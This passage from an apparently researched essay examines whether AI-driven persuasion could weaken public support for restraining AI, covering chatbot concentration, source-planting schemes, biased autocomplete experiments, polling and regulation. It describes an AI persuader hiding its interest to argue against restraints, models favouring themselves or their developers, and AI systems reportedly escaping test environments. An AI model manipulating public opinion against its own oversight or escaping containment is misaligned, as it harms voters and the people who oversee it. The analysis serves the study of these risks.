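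The article also calls for an international network of researchers and civil society groups to publish verified reports of influence operations, and for measures to stop platforms and private sellers from profiting from fake accounts. The reports could give divided audiences a common set of facts, if those audiences trusted the network.

Domestic politicians may block much of this, because they are among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. Platforms may also resist, since fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that earn them money. Labels or detectors would do little against a slanted story that real people share willingly.

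### Which routes does division block?

Division protects most against a campaign to convert a majority, because the campaign has to reach many audiences, withstand replies and keep its effect until a vote. Evidence from broadcasting supports this, but the cases also differ in many other ways, so the number of channels can explain only part of the gap between them. Cheap AI personas would weaken the protection by helping a campaign reach more audiences, but the campaign would still face replies.

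A divided information ecosystem helps a campaign that aims only to cause doubt or quarrels. Its stories can contradict each other, and it succeeds if different groups cannot agree on the facts in time to act. Division also helps a campaign that aims to turn AI safety into a party issue, because each party's supporters already hear mainly from their own leaders.

A divided information ecosystem has a mixed effect on attempts to win over a devoted minority. An isolated community makes it easier to recruit followers unnoticed and unopposed by outsiders, but it also keeps the movement small unless organised members carry it elsewhere, as the Rwandan militias did. For persuading a handful of decision-makers, how divided the national media are matters less than the variety of sources each official consults.

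A divided information ecosystem could either lessen a slow decline in collective judgement or make it worse. Groups that make independent mistakes can correct each other, as the 25 judges in the example do, but only if they still listen to each other. Division also doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are independent, because people who read different newspapers and vote for different parties may still ask the same chatbot.

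## Do a few widely used chatbots remove that protection?

Widely used chatbots have so far removed only part of that protection. Three assistants dominate the market, and different models often give much the same information in answer to the same question. But only about one person in ten gets news from a chatbot each week, and one in a hundred uses chatbots as their main source. Experiments show that slanted answers and writing suggestions can shift people's opinions, often without their noticing. The protection would therefore weaken if many more people formed their political opinions with help from one or two models.

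### How many people rely on the same few chatbots

OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users and handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles. The company has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

Estimates of ChatGPT's lead vary widely. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market at the end of May, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of activity across six chatbots at over 81% in September. Sensor Tower's shares are proportional to monthly users, so a person who uses two assistants seems to count twice.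 Both estimates could be right if many people use a second chatbot but use ChatGPT for most of their chats.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each competitor's market share and adding up the results. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same concentration. Sensor Tower's figures give 1 ÷ (0.464² + 0.277² + 0.103²), or about 3.3, and Graphite's give about 1.5. By either estimate, chatbots divide the public into far fewer separate audiences than the ten in the earlier example.

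But people also have other sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, based on the institute's annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Much of the growth was in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use is not rising in the UK and US.

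Young people and heavy news consumers are more likely to get news this way. 17% of the youngest age group do, compared with 5% of the oldest, and 18% of the heaviest news consumers do, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Heavy news consumers have plenty of other sources to compare with the chatbot and, if Zaller is right, are also better at rejecting messages that clash with their views.

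The 10% leaves out people who read AI-written answers on search pages, and probably many who ask a chatbot about politics but don't think of it as news. About 25% of American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to an estimate in The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*.

Chatbots can also influence how people judge their other sources. A Reuters Institute survey found that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. Someone who reads five newspapers but lets one chatbot decide which to believe loses some of the protection of having several sources. In the 27 countries where the survey asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. More than half of the users therefore rely mainly on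 the chatbot's version.

### How alike are different models' answers?

Having several chatbots to choose from protects people less if the chatbots all give the same answer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's answers did. It suggests this is because companies use similar designs and overlapping training methods. Rewording the question may not help much either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on four paraphrases of each of 30 questions and found that the answers stayed fairly consistent.

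These comparisons depend on what researchers count as similar. Many use software that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, then compares the lists. Two answers on the same subject can score highly even if they make different points. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pair that scored 0.85 out of 1, although human judges rated their similarity only 2 out of 5.

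Qiu and colleagues therefore used 25 separate measures to compare 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions. For each measure, they calculated the average difference between two answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between answers picked at random from all the questions. When they matched answers sentence by sentence, these differences were 0.263, 0.321 and 0.559. Their similarity score is

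(0.559 − 0.321) ÷ (0.559 − 0.263) ≈ 0.80.

A score of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than repeated answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly chosen answers. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning but only 0.34 for exact wording, so they mostly gave similar information in different words.

Models released between 2024 and 2026 became more alike in overall meaning but less alike in many other ways. They moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the difference between models changed significantly. Most of the 18 models studied were small or freely downloadable, so the results may not apply to the most popular chatbots.

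Models disagree more clearly on political questions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they agreed on some issues and split on others. For example, only DeepSeek and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, were the only pair that took the same side on every issue. A user may therefore be more likely to hear a different opinion after switching to another company's chatbot than after upgrading to the same company's next model.

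One model can also give different people different answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models shifted their political answers according to the user's stated ideology. After allowing for other factors, stated ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation in answers from the openly available models, depending on the model, while no other personal characteristic accounted for more than 2%. A chatbot that adapts like this is unlikely to convert everyone to one view. But it also won't give a divided country a shared account of an AI emergency, and people may mistake its agreement for independent support.

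### Changing a model for everyone at once

The quickest way to change what a popular chatbot tells people is to edit the instructions in its prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock. The single edit affected conversations across the platform, but the replies were so out of place that users noticed within hours.

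A provider that wanted to influence people without being caught would have to be subtler. Slipping opinions into conversations about other topics had very little effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so the provider would do better to slant the chatbot's answers to questions that users raised.

A slant could also come from training, in which case publishing the prompt would not reveal it. The slant need not be deliberate. If the people who rate a model's answers during training share a political outlook, the model may learn to favour it.

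Many companies build their products on the same models, so a slant in one model could appear under several brand names. Anyone can download and adapt an openly available model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that such models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to different models. People who consulted two apps built on the same model might think they had two independent opinions.

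Further training could remove part of an inherited slant. Qiu and colleagues followed two models through successive stages of training and found that each stage changed how the models worded and organised their answers. The study did not test political opinions, which might be harder or easier to remove.

### Planting sources for chatbots to repeat

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers without access to its prompt or training, because modern chatbots search the web. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom to support in the Democratic primary, a chatbot recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added a question-and-answer page to his website, the chatbot recommended him, and he now works on his online presence every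 day. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so the page may not have caused the change.

Changes to a source can reach chatbots quickly. Caucus AI, a company that studies how chatbots describe candidates, found that new material on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. An editor might remove a false claim soon afterwards, but some voters could already have read it.

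The consulting firm Visigent proposed a more ambitious plan in a presentation for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts in 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The firm would create hundreds of pages designed for chatbots, pay for placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and post on Reddit. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The report does not establish that his campaign accepted the plan or that it would have worked.

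Foreign governments can use the same methods. In October 2026 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, worries that a chatbot gives such claims more credibility than a social media post does.

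The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, publishes millions of articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found false claims in about 5% of answers. They thought chatbots cited the network mainly when reliable sources had written little on a subject, and they found little sign that the network had deliberately "groomed" the models. NewsGuard had chosen questions about claims that the network was spreading, which may partly explain its higher figure.

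Planted sources can get around the protection that rival chatbots offer, because the chatbots all search the same web. A false page about an obscure clause in an AI law might turn up in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude within the hour. But the law's supporters can publish pages too, so planting sources should work best on topics few people have written about, or in the short time before the other side replies.

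### Do slanted suggestions and answers change opinions?

People can absorb an AI's opinions while using it to help them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. They wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, while an assistant offered to complete their sentences with text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the assistant's.

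The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and occurred even when people rejected the suggested text. This was ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks about universal basic income. One reason is probably that everyone in the writing experiments was already thinking about the issue, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise it. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task, before any influence had much time to fade.

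Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the slant or the change in their own views. Warnings about possible bias did little to help. This conflicts with Orchinik and Rand's finding that a short warning made a chatbot substantially less persuasive. People may find it easier to resist someone else's arguments than text suggested in the middle of their own sentence, though the two studies also used different warnings.

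AI summaries on search pages have smaller effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes by 0.25 to 0.27 SD in the direction of the slant. Summaries at the top of the page, where search engines usually put them, influenced attitudes more than those in the middle.

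The effect on policy support was less consistent. Summaries that stressed harms shifted support for related policies by 0.23 SD, but those that stressed benefits shifted it by only 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. The summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI. Both might often be true of people looking up an unfamiliar AI law.

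The idea that a writing assistant could influence its user predates the current chatbots. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one answer changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model could sway a whole population if many people use it. A rough calculation shows how this depends on the model's reach. Suppose a slanted answer shifts opinion of a shutdown law by 0.25 SD, or about 6 points if opinions have an SD of 25, and the leading chatbot answers half of all questions about the law.

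| Share of voters who ask a chatbot about the law | Average shift if only the leading chatbot is slanted | Average shift if planted sources slant every chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 25% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |
| 100% | 3 points | 6 points |

If everyone consulted chatbots and planted sources slanted every chatbot's answers, the effect would be as large as that of the unanswered broadcast to 60% of the population in the earlier example. At current levels of use, a slant would matter only in a close vote. The table also assumes that nobody hears a reply and that the effect doesn't fade before polling day.

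### Power for whoever supplies persuasive AI

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could concentrate power whether or not everyone had equal access to it. If only rich companies, campaigns and governments could use the best systems, they would gain an advantage over everybody else. If both sides in a contest used the same system, the advantage would go to its supplier, who could decide which positions the model argued for.

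In a referendum on an AI law, for example, both campaigns might rely on a model from a company that the law would restrict. The company could have its model refuse to defend the law, but that would be obvious. It could also make the model write shorter, slower messages for the law's supporters. Those limits were enough to erase the AI's lead over the coached debaters. Their campaign might struggle to tell deliberate limits from an ordinary fault.

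The better the next-best model is, the weaker this power would be. In the *Science* study, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so a campaign that distrusted its supplier could run its own system. The campaign would lose some persuasiveness but could check the model's instructions.

A company that runs a popular chatbot also has the advantage that people already come to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each person. Campaigns struggle to get even 1% of voters to reply to a text message, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users. Slightly slanted answers to users' questions could therefore change more minds than a brilliant argument that few people read.

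Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how persuasive AI might spread power more widely. If it were cheap, small charities and grassroots campaigners could use it to compete with richer opponents. People might also end up better informed, since the AI persuades mainly by supplying information, though this depends on how accurate it is compared with the campaign messages it replaces. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, so the researchers argue that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and run these systems.

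### Rivals, audits and refusals

Competition gives companies a reason to avoid an obvious slant. ChatGPT had more than half the market until January 2026, and its decline since then shows that people do try other assistants. Uninstalls of ChatGPT reportedly rose by 295% after OpenAI formed a partnership with the US Department of Defense in February. But the app still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May, so those who left were a small part of its audience.

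People switch chatbots only if they notice something wrong, as Grok's users did. Most participants in the autocomplete experiments noticed nothing, and someone happy with a chatbot's answers has little reason to compare them with another's. Users could protect themselves by asking two companies' models important political questions, especially if they also opened the sources. Agreement between the two would still be weak evidence if both drew on the same planted page.

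Outside auditors can find slants that individual users miss, and testing a chatbot's answers is cheap. Suppose a balanced chatbot supports an AI law in half its answers and a slanted one in 40%. In 400 test conversations, an auditor would expect 200 supportive answers from the balanced chatbot and 160 from the slanted one. Chance would rarely move either number by more than about 20, so the difference would be easy to see.

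Such tests have already found problems. The New York Times reports that before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI-generated answers about the vote were inaccurate. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals. Auditors could still miss a slant that appeared only for certain users, so they would need to pose as people with different politics, locations and histories. An audit that took a month might also miss a slant that lasted only the two days before a vote.

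A model's refusals help when a customer tries to use it to persuade people, as when GPT-5.2 refused researchers' requests to promote conspiracy theories. But the company that supplies the model decides what it refuses. If that company wanted to influence the public, it could remove a refusal or apply it selectively, for example by letting the model argue against an AI law but not for it.

### How developers and the law treat the risk

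In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for before releasing a model. Under the 2023 version, it would not release a model whose persuasion risk was still "high" after safeguards. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These measures can stop a customer from running a campaign, but they do not limit how persuasive a model may become.

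Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could plausibly result.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory in China also treats persuasion as a serious risk. Liu and colleagues at the lab test whether models can change the opinions of people and of other models. An AI that could persuade a popular chatbot might reach that chatbot's users through it. The researchers' training method reduced the shift in models' opinions by up to 62% without making the models less capable, though this doesn't show that it would protect a chatbot from planted web pages.

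The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess in their most advanced models. The others are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies that don't sign to assess and reduce such risks too. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

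A test of how strongly a model can persuade one person could miss a mild slant in a chatbot that a billion people use. To catch it, an assessor would have to consider how many people rely on the model and examine the answers they get. The company doing the assessment might also be responsible for the slant. The European Commission could avoid this conflict of interest by using its power to demand access to a model and appoint independent experts, but it would have to do so before the vote in question.

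## Could people be talked out of wanting AI restrained?

Large majorities of Americans want more regulation of AI, and support grew during 2026. Turning them against regulation would take a bigger change in opinion than most persuasion experiments have produced. Getting them to stop caring about the issue might be easier, because few people treated AI as a priority until recently. Hardly any experiments have had an AI argue against restraints on AI, so we have to use research on other subjects as a rough guide.

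### How much support there is

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and people who said they loved the technology (57%) wanted more regulation.

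In a September poll reported in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The mention of slower development matters because it is easy to support regulation when a pollster mentions no drawback. Asked about guardrails for AI, 74% called it "very important" for the country to establish them. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

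*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it surveyed. People who knew more about AI were more supportive, while trust in technology firms made no clear difference. If that pattern holds, a campaign to make AI companies better liked might do little to reduce support for regulation.

Suppose a chatbot talked to every American about safety standards and was as persuasive as the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested on college fees. By a rough calculation, support for the standards would fall by about 20 points, from 86% to 66%. The same shift would cut the share wanting more regulation from 66% to 46%, but many of the people who changed their minds might want the rules left as they are. For as many Americans to want less regulation as want more, 27 in every 100 would have to switch from wanting more to wanting less.

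### Warnings, priorities and parties

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some AI company leaders also called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

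The clearest change around that time was that more people saw AI as a priority. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. The warnings may have caused much of the late rise, but the midterm campaign was under way in the same months, and the polls don't show how much each contributed. AI now ranks level with crime and taxes, though far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

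Some opinions barely changed. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The events of 2026 therefore seem to have drawn more attention to a worry many people already had.

Public attention to AI can fall as quickly as it rose. A persuader could undo the year's gain by getting only 14 in every 100 Americans to drop AI from their five priorities, without convincing any of them that AI was safe. A recession or a war could have the same effect without any persuasion. Competing priorities were also the most common objection in an older survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. In that survey, 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned that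 other priorities mattered more.

A split between the parties is another danger, and there are early signs of one. Since 2023, the share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a similar gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that development is too fast.

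Democrats and Republicans still agree that the government should keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults say this is extremely or very important, with similar shares in both parties. On AI, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, adds that distrust of the big technology companies crosses party lines.

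Republican support for restraint has not collapsed even though President Trump has opposed slowing AI development. This suggests that voters don't simply follow their leaders, though some Republicans may not know his position. His main argument is that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of Americans consider competing with China highly important, so his argument starts with less public support than human control does.

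### Experiments on opinions about AI

Most experiments on this subject tried to make people more worried about AI, not less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, which substantially affected their views. Another 718 people read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, such as how it "thinks". This wording made little or no difference.

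Live argument can also change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. But these people had chosen to attend, and their high starting estimate suggests they were not a typical audience.

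Campaigners disagree about which dangers to emphasise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction had the least, in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They wrote before the warnings of September 2026, and the rise in priority since then is some evidence against their argument. That evidence is inconclusive, because people may have been responding to news of AI systems escaping their test environments, which made the danger less abstract.

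Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the themes. In focus groups in July and August, the case for safety guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women when it began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups measure the immediate reactions of a small number of people, so they can't show whether the message's effect would last or hold up against opposing arguments.

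AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey that is the closest thing to a test of whether people can be reassured about AI. Its organisers showed members of the public arguments that AI is dangerous, sometimes with counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* gives the results for about 570 people. Without counterarguments, estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3%. When counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. Answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so a change this small may mean little. Still, the reversal suggests that counterarguments can talk some people out of worrying about AI when they have just heard the case for it.

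Support for regulation rests on more than the fear that AI will escape human control. When Navigator Research asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% effects on society such as fake content. A campaign that removed the fear of losing control would leave the other concerns in place. Concern about one risk also doesn't seem to reduce concern about others. In a study of more than 10,000 people reported by Neuroscience News, stories about future catastrophes made people more concerned about such catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms.

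### When an AI does the arguing

Few of these tests used an AI as the persuader. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that makes the case for existential risk from AI (x-risk). The evidence that it works comes from users' own ratings, and its creator worries that those who leave ratings are not representative.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful experiment, which was not designed to persuade people in one direction. The researchers asked 746 Americans to divide AI safety budgets among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the options included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance. In one version, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion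 on their behalf.

People's preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after the direct discussion and 13.9 points after the one in which an agent represented them. No comparison group reconsidered the budget without AI, so some of this change might have happened anyway. Participants were also choosing how to make AI safer, not whether to do so. The result suggests that people's detailed preferences about AI policy change easily, which could help an AI persuader redirect safety money towards measures that don't constrain it.

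Anthis and colleagues found, in almost 6,000 further discussions between agents representing simulated people, that an agent had more influence on the final budget if its instructions told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A government that consulted the public through such agents could therefore give extra influence to whoever wrote the most forceful instructions. Four in five human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

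An AI arguing against restraints on AI would face an extra difficulty because people who want AI restrained may well trust it less. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI less were harder for it to persuade. An AI could get round this by supplying arguments for humans to use, or by not making its interest in the question obvious.

### Do chatbots favour AI or the companies that make them?

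Chatbots tend to favour AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most of the recommendation lists, usually in first place. When the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. Recommending AI is different from opposing its regulation, since a person can invest in AI companies and still want them inspected. But constant recommendations could make people value AI more and think that restraining it would sacrifice more.

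Models also seem to favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments on this tendency and attributes it to models associating their own identity with positive qualities, which does not require feelings or consciousness.

The evidence that models favour their developers is less consistent. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models responded to a social media post that tagged an AI company by estimating how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its developer, Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that only some companies' models play down controversies about their developers.

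Testing whether a model can argue both sides of a question can miss a slant in its advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models that could argue either side almost equally well when asked. When a user asked for advice on a decision of their own, all six leaned towards the model's own position. The models differed most on public policy, where some nearly always agreed with the user, some pressed their own view and some declined to take a side. Someone auditing a chatbot for bias against an AI law would therefore need to ask it for advice, as a voter might, as well as asking it to argue each side.

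On most subjects, rival chatbots give users some protection against a slanted one. On AI regulation, the companies that make chatbots may share an interest in lighter rules, so a user who compared two companies' models could find the same slant in both. But the companies do not all want the same thing, as the calls for a slowdown showed.

### Lobbying, election spending and fake accounts

The largest organised efforts have mostly avoided arguing with the public about AI. Safe to Say, an advocacy site that supplies talking points to people who work on AI governance, reports that two competing AI super PACs spent $175 million on the 2026 primaries without running any adverts about AI. Super PACs are American political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The site also says there are 3,500 AI industry lobbyists, but it is a weak source for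 either figure because it campaigns on the issue.

If the account is right, the spending was meant to choose who makes the laws. A candidate can win on immigration or taxes and then vote on AI with few voters paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues compare the super PACs trying to elect opponents of AI regulation to the cryptocurrency industry's groups, which successfully campaigned for friendly legislators.

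The spending total doesn't show what the money achieved. Groups often back candidates who would have won anyway, and here the two sides spent against each other. Fear of the money might matter more than the adverts. A legislator who expected a super PAC to finance a challenger might drop an AI bill before any voter had seen an advert, and researchers who studied only election results would miss this.

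Some campaigning is covert. Tadepalli reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts that opposed controls on chip exports and argued that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Governments can use these controls to limit who can build powerful AI. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but they could still have an effect if legislators' staff or journalists mistook them for real public opposition, though nobody has shown that this happened.

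### Attachment to chatbots

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with GPT-5. Users who had become attached to the older model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

The episode supports part of the story Barnes told about AI companions. Attached users did organise, apparently without a company or an AI directing them, and they won a concession, although they lost in the end. But they were pressing a business that wanted to keep their subscriptions, which is easier than getting a legislature to weaken a law. They also wanted a particular product back, and many of them might have been happy to see AI companies regulated.

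Experiments have not yet connected attachment to chatbots with political views. The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether people who felt closer to a chatbot became less willing to restrain AI. An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues studied 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots. A short conversation changed "local" sentiments but not "global" ones about AI in general, though such a conversation is very different from a year with a companion.

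Frequent users today are more hopeful about AI than other people, but most still want it restrained. In Navigator Research's poll, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who rarely or never used it. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the 66% among the whole public. The poll can't show whether using AI changed their views, and there could still be a small, devoted group of users who oppose all restraint.

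Attachment would become more of a threat if many people came to believe that AI systems can suffer, because they might think it cruel to shut one down. AI companies disagree about how to respond. Anthropic, which says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, announced a ban in October 2026 on sustained and needless cruelty towards them, according to Business Standard. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious. He also argues, according to TechSpot, that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

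Suleyman's warning is about how models will behave, and the effect on the public is a separate question. A company that takes its models' welfare seriously might lead some users to object to shutting them down. For now, few people seem to think this way. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 possible concerns about AI, the suffering of AI systems worried them least, by a clear margin. Sympathy would not necessarily turn people against restraint, because someone could want a model treated decently and still want officials to be able to switch it off.

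### How far policy follows opinion

Politicians in democracies generally respond to public opinion, but much less when the public is not paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome when few people rank an issue among the most important problems. They also cite campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns that got an issue onto the political agenda by making it more prominent. On this view, the rise in AI's priority from 7% to 21% may matter more to legislators than the six-point rise in support for regulation.

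American policy has not caught up with either. Two-thirds of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, but he continues to resist a slowdown. The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill. California has moved faster, though not only because of public concern.

This weak connection limits what a persuader could gain by changing public opinion. If an 86% majority has not been enough to get national safety standards passed, losing that majority would only make them less likely to pass in future. A persuader who wanted to keep things as they are might not need to change anyone's mind, as long as voters continued to care more about other things.

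Politicians could risk more by taking away a protection than by failing to create one. According to a discussion among pollsters at The Argument, polls had shown that ending the US constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Repealing an AI law might provoke a similar reaction, especially if an accident followed. But abortion was familiar to nearly everyone, whereas few voters would notice the loss of an auditing rule.

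### Which defences would outlast a change in opinion?

Laws with their own enforcement would last longest. The European Commission, for example, would keep its powers over AI models until legislators changed the law. A public hostile to those powers could still weaken them sooner by making officials reluctant to use them.

Safety work inside AI companies depends on public opinion less directly, but it could disappear faster. Companies do some of it to reassure customers and avoid stricter laws. If people stopped caring, a company could cut its testing without a vote or a public debate, and outsiders might not find out for months. Legal duties and independent auditors would make this harder.

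Defences that exist only as proposals are much more exposed to a shift in public opinion. Legislators have less reason to spend time on California's plan for emergency shutdown powers or the federal kill switch bill when voters lose interest. Once enacted, an emergency power would remain law even if the public stopped seeing the danger, but the official holding it might then hesitate to cut off a service that millions of people relied on.

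Vigilance would probably fade first. Polls could still show large majorities for regulation, since a person can tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then never think about it again.

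## Would a far more capable AI escape these limits?

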